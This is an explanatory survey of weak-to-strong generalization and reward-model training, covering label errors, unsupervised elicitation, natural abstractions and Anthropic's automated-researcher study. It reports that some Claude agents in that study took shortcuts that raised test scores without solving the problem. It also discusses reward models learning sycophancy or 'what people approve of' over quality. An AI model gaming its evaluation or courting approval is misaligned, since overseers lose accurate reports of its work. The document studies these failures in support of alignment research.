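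Replacing human labelers with an AI doesn't necessarily remove patterned errors. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, a Google language model, judged responses against Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Researchers then fitted a reward model to these judgments by assigning a weight to each item in a rubric. The weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

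Because each weight has a readable meaning, developers can notice a bias like this and penalize it. A rubric also makes it harder for the reward model to learn a bias that depends on something no item represents. This deliberately uses the mechanism behind the misfit inequality, and it carries the same risk, because the rubric may also leave out something that matters.

### Which experiment do human labels resemble?

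Human labels probably most resemble those in the SciQ experiment where Burns and colleagues added random flips to an imperfect supervisor's labels. Labelers' slips and personal tastes average out, like the random flips, but their shared tastes and blind spots remain, like the supervisor's own mistakes. A reward model trained on enough of these labels should therefore level off near the labelers' shared judgment.

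If labelers share a taste for long responses or lists, a reward model should learn it quickly, because length and lists are about as easy to detect as prompt length was in the second set of experiments. But such a taste distorts the labels much less than the errors in those experiments did. Burns and colleagues made every label wrong on the longest prompts, while a taste for length only makes the longer response somewhat more likely to win. When one response is clearly better, most labelers will still choose it, and the reward model can learn to do the same.

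It is harder to predict whether a reward model will copy mistakes that people make because a task is too difficult. To copy a labeler who overlooks a bug, the model has to predict which bugs people overlook. A larger model may be better at predicting this, but it is also better at finding the bug. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copy fewer errors, but we can't tell from this result which effect would be stronger with human labelers.

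Developers could try to avoid such mistakes by training only on examples that people can judge reliably, as the developers of the vault's reporter do. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings, by finetuning models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as without finetuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, models were generally more accurate when their training included harder examples, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well.

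To test more directly whether small models are a fair substitute for people, Burns and colleagues propose having third-grade children supervise the strongest available model. If larger student models copied more of the children's errors, we could infer little about human labels from the encouraging trend with small-model supervisors.

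## Does the gain come from concepts the pretrained model already had?

On an optimistic view of weak-to-strong training, the student learns almost nothing from the labels because the pretrained model already represents which of two responses is better. The labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to report. Flawed labels can do that, just as an adult who knows what a giraffe looks like can recognize one in a bad drawing.

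If the gain comes from concepts the pretrained model already had, a student should be more accurate than its labels even when its network is frozen and only the head is trained, because the head only has to learn to use a distinction the network already represents. The gain should also depend on pretraining, whereas averaging out random errors works even in networks without pretraining. And a capable model should judge well with very few labels or none.

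### Gains with a frozen network

Burns and colleagues repeated some of their language tasks with frozen networks, training only a linear head on each model. They trained the supervisor's head on correct labels and the student's head on the supervisor's predictions. Training ran for up to 200 passes through the data, compared with two in the finetuning runs, and stopped where the student agreed best with the supervisor's predictions on held-out data. Accuracy was lower than with finetuning, but the pattern of gains was similar.

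Training on the weak labels can't have created the distinctions these heads used. But the pretraining data probably included questions like those in the benchmarks, so pretraining may have come close to training the students directly on the task.

An experiment with images avoids this problem. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. The students were linear heads on frozen DINO models, which learn from pictures without category labels. The researchers trained the heads on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs and tested them on another 10,000.

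| Frozen features | AlexNet's accuracy | Student | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 41.5% |

Both students trained on the same labels, so the larger gain with ViT-B/8 has to come mostly from its features. (Its PGR is lower only because its ceiling is much higher.) This is good evidence for the pretraining claim, at least for images. A stricter test would add a student with the same architecture but random weights, to measure how much a linear head can gain without pretraining.

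*Position* (2026), a paper on what counts as unsupervised learning in computer vision, warns that a method may seem to discover meaningful categories when it is really exploiting what the pretrained features already contain. Optimists about reward models hope for this kind of reuse, but it raises the question of where the features came from. The vision model DINO was trained without category labels, but people had gathered its ImageNet photographs category by category, so human choices still shaped its features.

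Frozen features don't guarantee a gain, either. In the SciQ experiment from the previous section, the student's head had access to everything its supervisor used, and it copied the supervisor's errors. Nothing in DINO's training would lead it to represent AlexNet's errors. But a language model pretrained on human writing contains a lot of information about the mistakes people make, so it is less like DINO than it first appears.

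### Finetuning on bad labels improves the features

Burns and colleagues also finetuned the network on weak labels, froze it, and trained a new linear head on gold labels. This head reached 78% accuracy on language tasks, which closes 60% of the gap between the strict readout (72%) and full finetuning (82%), both trained on gold labels.

The last step behind the 78% used gold labels, so it is not a weak-to-strong result. The network's own head, trained only on weak labels, did noticeably worse. So the finetuned activations contained a more accurate distinction than the model's output reflected. Burns and colleagues connect this to earlier work on biased training data, in which a finetuned model gave very biased answers even though a linear head could recover the intended concept from its activations.

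Training on the weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the network, even though the labels were full of errors, which is encouraging for the optimistic view. It's hard to see how the network could have learned from these labels a distinction more accurate than the labels themselves, so it presumably had much of that distinction already, in a form that a linear head couldn't use.

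But the same numbers are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the pretrained model's activations already represent the concept and the labels only identify it. Training had to change the representation before a head could do better than 72%, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how much of the concept the model already had and how much it learned during that training.

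Finetuning on any task adapts the network to the question format, which might make its representation of the answers more linear whatever the labels are. There is no comparison with finetuning on the text alone, as in generative finetuning, or on shuffled labels. Either would show how much of the six-point improvement depended on the weak labels.

### Asking the model directly

If a capable model already represents which response is better, a developer could prompt it for the answer instead of training it on weak labels. One criticism of the weak-to-strong design is that any training method should have to beat this baseline. When people can't tell which of two outputs is better, their labels are close to random, and no sensible developer would train on them. A more natural approach would be to teach the model to follow instructions on tasks that people can judge, then instruct it to do well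 on the rest.

Burns and colleagues tested a version of this on seven language tasks. Most of their models did poorly when prompted with a description of the task, with or without five correctly labeled examples. The largest models did much better, and on many tasks prompting them with five examples worked about as well as finetuning them on the full set of gold labels.

They also tried prompts whose examples carried the weak supervisor's labels. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive finetuning on the weak labels, although finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better. A handful of weak labels can therefore do as much as thousands, which supports the idea that labels mainly point the model to concepts it already has. Label quality still mattered, because prompts with weak labels did worse than prompts with gold ones.

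So the criticism of naive training is fair at the largest model sizes, at least on public benchmarks. Burns and colleagues suspect that those benchmarks overstate how well prompting in particular works, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has seen. The ChatGPT comparisons don't include a prompting baseline, though it would have been most informative there.

### A reward model with no preference labels

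Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and trained reward models on labels that the pretrained model had generated itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. If $D$ is a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, its score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) \;-\; I(D).$$

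$P$ is the probability the pretrained model gives to a label when its prompt contains the other labeled examples, $D_{-i}$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and also B better than A. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

The search starts by giving random labels to a few examples, usually eight. At each step it picks an example, assigns it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

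If the labels so far mark honesty as more harmless than lying, the model will assign a high probability to writing correct code being more harmless than hacking the tests that check the code, because one idea of harmlessness explains both labels. The score is higher when labels agree in this way, but it doesn't measure whether they are correct.

For the preference experiment, Wen and colleagues used Alpaca, a dataset of user requests that each come with two assistant responses. They ran ICM on 2,048 training examples with a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model and finetuned that model on the resulting labels. The finetuned model was right on 68.0% of 933 test examples, where the gold label was the majority vote of four people. The same model got 65.5% when finetuned on the dataset's human labels, which came from one annotator per example, and 65.2% when finetuned on labels from GPT-4o.

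The published error margins of 0.5 to 0.7 points reflect variation between training runs, but not variation from which examples are in the test set. If two models disagree on 20% of 933 examples, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points from this second source alone. A 2.5-point lead is therefore modest evidence that ICM beat human labels, and fairly good evidence that it did about as well.

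Wen and colleagues write that they were very skeptical of this result at first. They reran the method on copies of the data with the labels removed, and one member of the team reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. Starting the search with entirely wrong labels on a dataset of factual questions lowered accuracy only moderately.

Asking the pretrained model directly was much less accurate. On Alpaca and two other datasets, its accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimized prompt. The model evidently contained information about which responses people prefer, but prompting didn't elicit it. Poor accuracy from a prompt, like poor accuracy from a strict readout, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

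### Why the model's own errors did so little harm

In another comparison, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the ICM labels. The ICM labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. This seems at first to contradict the SciQ experiment, where random errors did far less damage than a supervisor's patterned errors.

The two results are compatible if the labels' errors come from different sources. A weak supervisor's mistakes can cause the student to miss questions it would have gotten right. ICM's mistakes are mostly ones the model would make anyway, so training on them does little harm. Random errors put wrong labels on examples the model could judge correctly, and a prompt with perhaps 160 examples is too short to average them out. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that ICM labels fit the model's own understanding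 of the task.

This also limits the method. It can bring out the judgment the model would make with the right prompting, but it cannot correct that judgment.

Two further experiments show what labels are still needed for. In one, the researchers invented a person who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model represents whether a poem mentions the sun, but without preference labels, nothing connected that distinction to "better".

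The other experiment asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people got 60% right on the test and 53.8% on the 48 examples they labeled for training. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while prompting the model with the human labels scored well below that. The pretrained model could already make this distinction much better than the labelers could, and their labels were too inaccurate to elicit all of that ability.

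### From labels to an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used ICM in a setting closer to commercial training. They labeled 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on high-quality human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one whose reward model used ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

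Those scores came from a reward model built on Claude 4 Opus. If similar pretraining gave that reward model and Claude 4 Sonnet similar preferences, the reward model would favor an assistant that learned from Sonnet's own judgments. Blind comparisons by people would be a better test.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on moral questions. Researchers used ICM to label 4,000 examples, trained a reward model on them, used that model to label the rest of their data, and trained a final reward model on everything. The final model chose the more morally reasonable response between 71.3% and 75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model with human supervision.

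The pretraining data for all of these models already contained a lot of implicit human supervision, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. For preferences, that supervision includes reviews, advice columns, and arguments in which someone explains why one answer is better than another. The pretraining data might also have included some of the test questions. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama, whose pretraining data isn't public, but they say the data for the Claude experiment was certainly not in Claude's pretraining data.

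Leakage doesn't undermine the claim that the knowledge came from pretraining, but it makes the results a poor guide to tasks on which no one has written down a good judgment. It also raises the possibility that the concept these models learned from the pretraining text is "what people approve of".

### "Good response" or "what people approve of"

A pretrained language model could represent both whether an answer is correct and whether readers will like it. To predict text that depends on whether code works or an explanation is correct, it has to represent these things to some degree. It also has to predict praise, upvotes and complaints, and representing what readers like helps with that. The second concept is less demanding than the human simulator because it only captures what readers generally like.

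The two concepts differ when people are reliably fooled, for instance by a confident wrong answer. The Alpaca experiment can't separate them because its gold labels are votes.

As with the human simulator, the evidence for the wrong concept grows with the number of labels, even when the labels are noisy. Suppose the concepts agree on 90% of pairs, and each label records what people approve of, except that 25% of labels flip at random. Then "approved of" predicts 75% of the labels and "good" predicts 70%. Only the disputed pairs carry evidence about which concept produced the labels. Each of them favors "approved of" by an average of

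$$0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.25} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.79 \text{ bits}.$$

Random label errors increase the number of pairs an ideal learner needs, but they don't change which concept it eventually favors. After 100 pairs, about ten of them disputed, it would favor "approved of" by roughly 240 to 1, and after 1,000 pairs by an overwhelming 79 bits. With 45% of labels flipped, 1,000 pairs give only 2.9 bits, but 100,000 give 290.

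A reward model's head can give some weight to each concept, and training may stop with a mixture of them. But the loss consistently pushes the mixture toward whichever concept fits the labels better.

### Wentworth's hopeful argument

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argues that a model trained on noisy labels might still learn the right concept. Image networks often have a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, although nobody designed it to. He explains this with what he calls natural abstractions. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise overwhelms it, but a few summary facts about the tree still affect distant things predictably. A system with limited capacity predicts best by representing those facts, so many different systems should arrive at the same concept.

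Wentworth thinks human values may be like this too, a component of the concept "human" much as a branching pattern is a component of "tree". He thinks there is about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will contain a simple representation of human values.

Human feedback measures those values imperfectly. But he argues that if the feedback is noisy enough, it will be consistent with the real values as well as with whatever process produced it. A learner that already has a simple representation of the values can then score well by using, in his words, "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy", and may never learn to model the feedback process, which would score higher.

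This requires labels good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people produced them. Wentworth says that such labels may not exist, and the calculation above suggests why. Enough data will reveal how people produced the labels, unless the two concepts almost never disagree or "approved of" is much harder for the learner to represent. He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would expose the difference.

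Even if the simple representation exists, he gives only a 10 to 20% chance that training would align a system with it, and about a 10% chance that the whole path works in the short term. He thinks the most likely failure is that training produces a system optimized to look as if it is doing what people want. This resembles a reward model that relies on the concept "approved of".

In the discussion below the post, Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are. As a rough test for a natural abstraction, he suggests checking whether people can grasp the concept from a few examples without a definition. "What people approve of" seems to pass that test at least as easily as "good".

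### Same labels, different values

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained on identical labels have different values when they start from different pretrained models. Their values should be much the same if many systems arrive at the same concept of a good response and the labels only indicate which concept to use.

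The researchers had reward models score every word in the vocabulary as a response to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

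Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama consistently ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The pretrained models already showed the same tendencies in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training to follow instructions or judge responses.

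Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences to remove most of the gap. That wasn't enough for models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favored relationship words even more than Gemma's did. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training included a term meant to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

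This supports the pretraining claim, since pretraining clearly affects what a reward model's score measures. It also complicates the concept claim, because the same labels led to different scores. Either the base models have different concepts of a good response, or the labels fit several concepts and the base model determines which one the reward model uses.

The second explanation is at least partly right. Preference datasets consist mostly of requests for help and contain little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model's tendencies determine how the reward model scores answers to that question. The question also has no correct answer, so neither tendency is an error in the way a weak supervisor's mistake is.

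The overlap is also large. On average, about five of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models concerned relationships, compared with nearly four of ten for the Llama-based models. The base models seem to have similar values with different emphases, but not a single shared concept.

### An experiment that could separate the concepts

The closest existing experiments are in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each task had two possible distinctions, and the prompt named the intended one. One dataset contained political statements that were true or false and leaned left or right, with no correlation between the two. Another contained comments that could be toxic or have some other feature, such as being sexually explicit.

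They tried several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some used no labels, including a method related to ICM that needs less compute. Another trained a linear head on labeled comparisons of numbers, in the hope that it would generalize to judging truth. Most methods found whichever distinction was more prominent in the model, regardless of which one the prompt specified. These methods did well when the prompt was about political leaning and badly when it was about truth.

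Canavan and colleagues also took math problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and had a character in the prompt agree with one at random. This lowered accuracy, as did other prominent features unrelated to correctness. Approval is prominent in much human writing, so a method that relies on prominence could easily find approval instead of quality.

None of these tasks used preference labels, which are meant to select the right distinction when the prompt can't. To find out which distinction the labels select, researchers would need pairs in which one response is demonstrably better, and a survey of which response people approve of. A pair might contain a clumsy program that works and an elegant one with a subtle bug, or a correct answer and a popular misconception. The better and worse responses should match on average in length and tone, so that a head can't succeed by detecting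 style.

The researchers would first freeze a pretrained network and train two linear heads on it, one to predict the better response and one to predict the approved response, using some of the pairs where these differ. If either head failed on new pairs of this kind, the network wouldn't represent that concept in a form a linear head could read, and the comparison would be unfair. They would then train a third head only on pairs where the better response is also the approved one. Those labels fit both concepts perfectly, so the third head's choices on pairs where the concepts conflict would show which one a head on this network learns by default.

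Next, they would add conflicting pairs with ordinary human labels, a few at a time. The share of these pairs at which the head's predictions start to match the survey would directly measure Wentworth's window. Repeating the experiment with finetuning would show whether changing the network shifts that share. Repeating it with Llama, Gemma and Qwen would show whether the result depends on the labels or on the base model.

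## How close to full recovery have newer methods come?

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.97 on preference data in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. That is nearly full recovery, compared with about a tenth of the gap for naive training on the ChatGPT comparisons in 2023. But their strongest methods work largely by checking the weak labels against the strong model's own judgments, and the search for better methods used test-set scores throughout.

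### The Anthropic experiment

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer pretrained model with eight times as many. Both trained on pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human preferences. The test combined held-out pairs from those collections with pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so the PGR figures cover both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

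In the published pseudocode, the student takes both responses together and outputs the probability that the first one is better, so it is not quite a reward model. Swapping the order of the responses can change its output, which can't happen with a scoring head that rates each response separately.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods:

- training on all the weak labels
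- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which takes labels from the strong model itself
- using reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. As in the 2023 experiment, which used different models and data, ordinary training on weak labels recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

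The study's main purpose was to test whether AI agents could do this kind of research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, spent five more days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results. Their best method reached 0.97.

### Checking the labels against the strong model

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, the best of which scored 0.93.

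| Method | PGR | What it uses to judge or order the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | A direction in the strong model's activations, and whether its answers survive swapping the responses |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | The strong model's answers when prompted |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Whether similar examples, by the strong model's activations, have the same label |
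| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | The supervisor's confidence |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Predictions from students trained on half the weak labels, and how much the loss on each example falls |

The first method begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a linear readout of the strong model's activations without using labels. The readout has to give opposite answers when the two responses swap places. CCS tries every layer and keeps the one where this works best. It doesn't determine which end of the readout means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.

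The method then compares each weak label with the CCS answer. If they agree, the example's weight is the higher of the two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is a small fraction of the lower one. For example, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a fraction of one tenth, the weight is 0.9 when they agree and 0.06 when they don't. The student then trains for one pass on data sampled according to these weights.

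The last stage uses no labels. It makes small random changes to the student's LoRA weights and moves them in directions that raise a fitness score on 200 unlabeled training pairs. Let $p$ be the student's probability that response A is better when A comes first, and $p'$ its probability that B is better when B comes first. The score is the average of

$$\big(1 - |p - (1-p')|\big)\cdot|2p-1|.$$

The first factor measures consistency, and the second measures confidence. A student with $p = 0.9$ and $p' = 0.2$ scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A student that favors whichever response comes first, with $p = p' = 0.9$, scores $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

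But a student that confidently picks the longer response in either order, with $p = 0.95$ and $p' = 0.05$, scores 0.90. The score rewards any confident preference that doesn't depend on order, even one unrelated to quality. Only the earlier training on weak labels teaches the student to prefer better responses. The consistency term would also do nothing for a reward model with a scoring head, because such a model always gives $p = 1 - p'$.

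The process runs 16 times from different random seeds, and the final prediction averages the 16 students' predictions after discarding outliers. Averaging usually improves accuracy whatever the models learned from, so some of the 0.93 may come from averaging rather than better use of the labels. A fairer comparison would set the ceiling by averaging 16 models trained on gold labels.

### Overruling a label with Bayes' rule

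The posterior method treats the weak label and the strong model's prediction as separate pieces of evidence. It prompts the frozen base model with each pair, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the answers favor A over B. These answers give a prior probability for each pair before the weak label is used.

Suppose the weak label says A is better, and such labels are right 65% of the time. The strong model's prior for A is 0.2. Bayes' rule gives

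$$P(A \mid \text{label A}) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.2}{0.65 \times 0.2 + 0.35 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.13}{0.41} \approx 0.32.$$

The label raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.32, but B is still more likely, so the method overrides the label. The method follows a label that is right 65% of the time only if the strong model's prior for the labeled choice is above 0.35. If the supervisor were no better than chance, the posterior would equal the prior, and the student would train on the strong model's predictions alone.

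The method has no gold labels showing that the supervisor is right 65% of the time, so it estimates this accuracy by comparing the two models' answers. For example, the strong model might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on each pair in a group, while the weak label matches that answer 62% of the time. If the weak label is right with probability $r$, then $0.9r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.62$, which gives $r = 0.65$. The actual method lets $r$ vary from pair to pair, depending on the supervisor's confidence and on how stable the strong model's answers are across prompts.

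This estimate is only as accurate as the strong model's probabilities. Suppose the strong model is overconfident, and A is really better on 40% of the pairs where the model gives A a probability of 0.2. The correct posterior for A is then 0.55, so the method has rejected a label that was more likely right than wrong. If both models make the same mistakes, their agreement will also make the supervisor look more reliable than it is.

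After computing the posteriors, the method trains a student on them, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and repeats. A model that trains partly on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, found this on eight reasoning and knowledge datasets. When they relabeled the data with a trained student and trained a second student on the new labels, accuracy fell, which they attribute to overconfidence. Mixing the student's labels with the weak ones helped, but still gave worse results than the weak labels alone. Unlike the posterior method, their mixing did not account for how reliable each label was.

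### Selecting labels that fit the student's representation

Overlap density doesn't change any labels or ask the strong model for an answer. It takes the frozen model's activations for each pair and scores the example on four measures:

- whether a linear readout trained on other examples can predict the weak label
- whether pairs with similar activations have the same label
- whether there are many such similar pairs
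- whether the supervisor was moderately confident, with a probability near 0.89 for its choice

The student then trains on the half of the examples with the highest combined scores.

This resembles Lang and colleagues' argument that a mislabeled example is easy to correct when its neighbors are labeled correctly. Here the method drops such an example before training. But the method is less useful against systematic errors. If the supervisor always prefers longer responses, and length can be read from the activations, its mistakes about length will be predictable and will match their neighbors' labels, so they would pass the first two tests.

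The remaining two methods depend least on what the pretrained model already represents. MDL curriculum sorts the examples by the supervisor's confidence. The student trains for two passes on the half with higher confidence, then for three passes on all the examples at half the learning rate. Epiplexity splits the data in two, trains a strong model on each half, and uses each model to relabel the other half. It then measures how much the loss on each example falls during training and moves the labels that were hardest to learn toward 0.5.

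### What a PGR of 0.97 is evidence for

The two highest-scoring methods in the table support the claim that the strong model already represented a useful distinction between better and worse responses. CCS finds a direction in activations that existed before any training on preferences, and the posterior method uses the frozen model's answers to prompts. Neither method could correct the supervisor if the strong model had no information about which response was better. Similarly, in the ICM experiments, a pretrained model's own labels worked about as well as human ones.

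The same results are weak evidence of what a reward model learns from ordinary training on flawed labels. When a method overrides a label because it conflicts with the strong model's prediction, the correction comes from the strong model, and the labels may serve mainly to indicate which distinction to use. The 0.23 reached by the best of the known methods is more relevant to ordinary training.

MDL curriculum is a partial exception. It uses only the weak labels and their confidence, yet it reached 0.68. This is surprising because training on confident weak labels was one of the four methods that the researchers had tuned for seven days without getting past 0.23. Perhaps the student benefits greatly from eventually seeing the less confident labels too. Or the agents may have tried so many variations that one happened to do unusually well on this test set.

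The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, which is used to choose between methods, not to measure how well the chosen one performs. Some agents also took shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

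We can roughly estimate how much picking the best of many scores inflates the result. Suppose the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, and the scores of equally good methods vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 100 such methods will look about 1.25 points better than average, which adds 0.125 to PGR. That is more than the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, but far less than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. Repeated rounds of selection could add more.

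Applying the methods to new tasks is a better check. The researchers took two of the agents' methods from the chat data and used them to judge math and coding answers, adjusting only the settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers to prompts, so it could only recover knowledge already in the model, and those answers were much weaker on code than on math.

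These results make it unlikely that overfitting to the chat test set explains the whole gain, but they are not a test on new preference data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also warn that on math and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on the out-of-distribution test too, so passing such a test doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### The trial on production data

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

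According to the researchers' own account, this trial used the posterior method, which had scored 0.78 on the original data. It therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Anthropic and The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nonetheless describe it as a trial of the agents' most effective method.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's prior. They asked the base model to choose between A and B with a single token, and on production data its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. By Bayes' rule, a label that says A and is right 65% of the time gives A a posterior of 0.32 if the prior is 0.2, but 0.60 if the prior is 0.45, so the label stands in the second case. Nearly all the other labels would stand too, so the student would get something close to ordinary training on the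 weak labels.

They suspect that better prompting would have worked, such as letting the model reason before it answers. This is plausible, since simple prompts also failed to bring out much of a base model's ability to judge in the ICM experiments. But production comparisons might also be harder, with both responses coming from capable models and differing only slightly. In that case the base model may have little information that isn't already in the labels.

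No independent replication of April's 0.97 result seems to have appeared by early October 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used newer agents on different problems, such as deception and sycophancy. When tested on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, the best methods still reduced the failures they targeted. A similar test on new preference pairs would resolve much of the doubt about the 0.97 result.

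### Changing how much each label counts

Other recent methods try to get more out of weak preference labels without asking the strong model for its opinion. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, build on Tao and Li's experiments with very small supervisors. They multiply the loss on each pair by the supervisor's confidence,

$$C = 2\,\sigma(\Delta) - 1,$$

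where $\Delta$ is how far the supervisor scores its preferred response above the other. A lead of 0.4 points gives a weight of 0.20, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.76.

Afzali and colleagues report that a model trained this way, with human labels on only 20% of the data, did better than one trained entirely on human labels. Even without the weighting, training only on the 30% of pairs where the supervisor was most confident worked better than training on human labels. This fits Tao and Li's finding that small models mostly disagree with people on close pairs, where the human label carries little information.

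Afzali and colleagues trained language models with DPO, so their experiment doesn't measure the accuracy of a reward model. They counted how often an existing reward model scored a language model's responses after DPO higher than its responses before DPO, and they ran each experiment once. The gain may come from the choice of pairs rather than their labels. Human labels might do just as well if the training gave more weight to the same clear pairs.

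In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the naive loss with the reversed KL divergence that Mulgund and Pabbaraju also used, and independently prove a similar guarantee.

The two losses treat a confident student very differently. If the student's probability is $p$ and the weak label is $q$, the slopes with respect to the student's score difference are

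$$\text{naive: } p - q, \qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right].$$

For a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the naive slope is 0.50 and the reverse slope is 0.36. If the student is at 0.98, the naive slope rises to 0.68 and the reverse slope falls to 0.09. The reverse loss therefore does little to change the student's confident answers, whether they are right or wrong, and the confidence loss has the same limitation. A student flexible enough to fit every label can still copy the supervisor under the reverse loss.

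Yao and colleagues found that the reverse losses beat the ordinary ones in most of their settings, which included reward modeling. A third approach is to use several supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* describes RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it trains the student. RAVEN gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors.

### High recovery of a small gap

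Some recent papers report a high PGR on preference data because there was hardly any gap to recover. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is an extreme example. It has two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers over three turns, then trains four small models on gold labels with the arguments included in their input. The average of the small models' predictions becomes the weak label.

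On Anthropic's preference dataset, this method had a PGR of 70%, twice that of naive training. But the supervisor's accuracy was 48.8%, the student's 50.2% and the ceiling's 50.8%, while guessing gives 50%. None of the models had learned to judge the responses, so this PGR isn't informative. The method's PGR of 76.5% on the science questions in SciQ is more credible, because the models were right more than 90% of the time. Some of that gain still comes from better weak labels, since the PGR formula uses the accuracy of a supervisor trained without the debates and so counts any improvement in the labels as recovery.

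Le and colleagues give a more informative set of results, with reward models trained on six preference datasets and two families of models. They propose a method called ANCHOR that keeps the student's activations close to those of the original pretrained model. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} + \lambda D,$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between the student's last-layer activations and those of a frozen copy, taken over the tokens of both responses. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the student back, and the smallest value they tried, 0.0001, worked best.

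ANCHOR penalizes changes to the activations, which brings finetuning closer to the fixed representation that the misfit theorems assume. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was about 5.3 points. Naive training recovered 1.7 of those points, early stopping 2.5, and ANCHOR 3.6. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the activations recovered 2.7.

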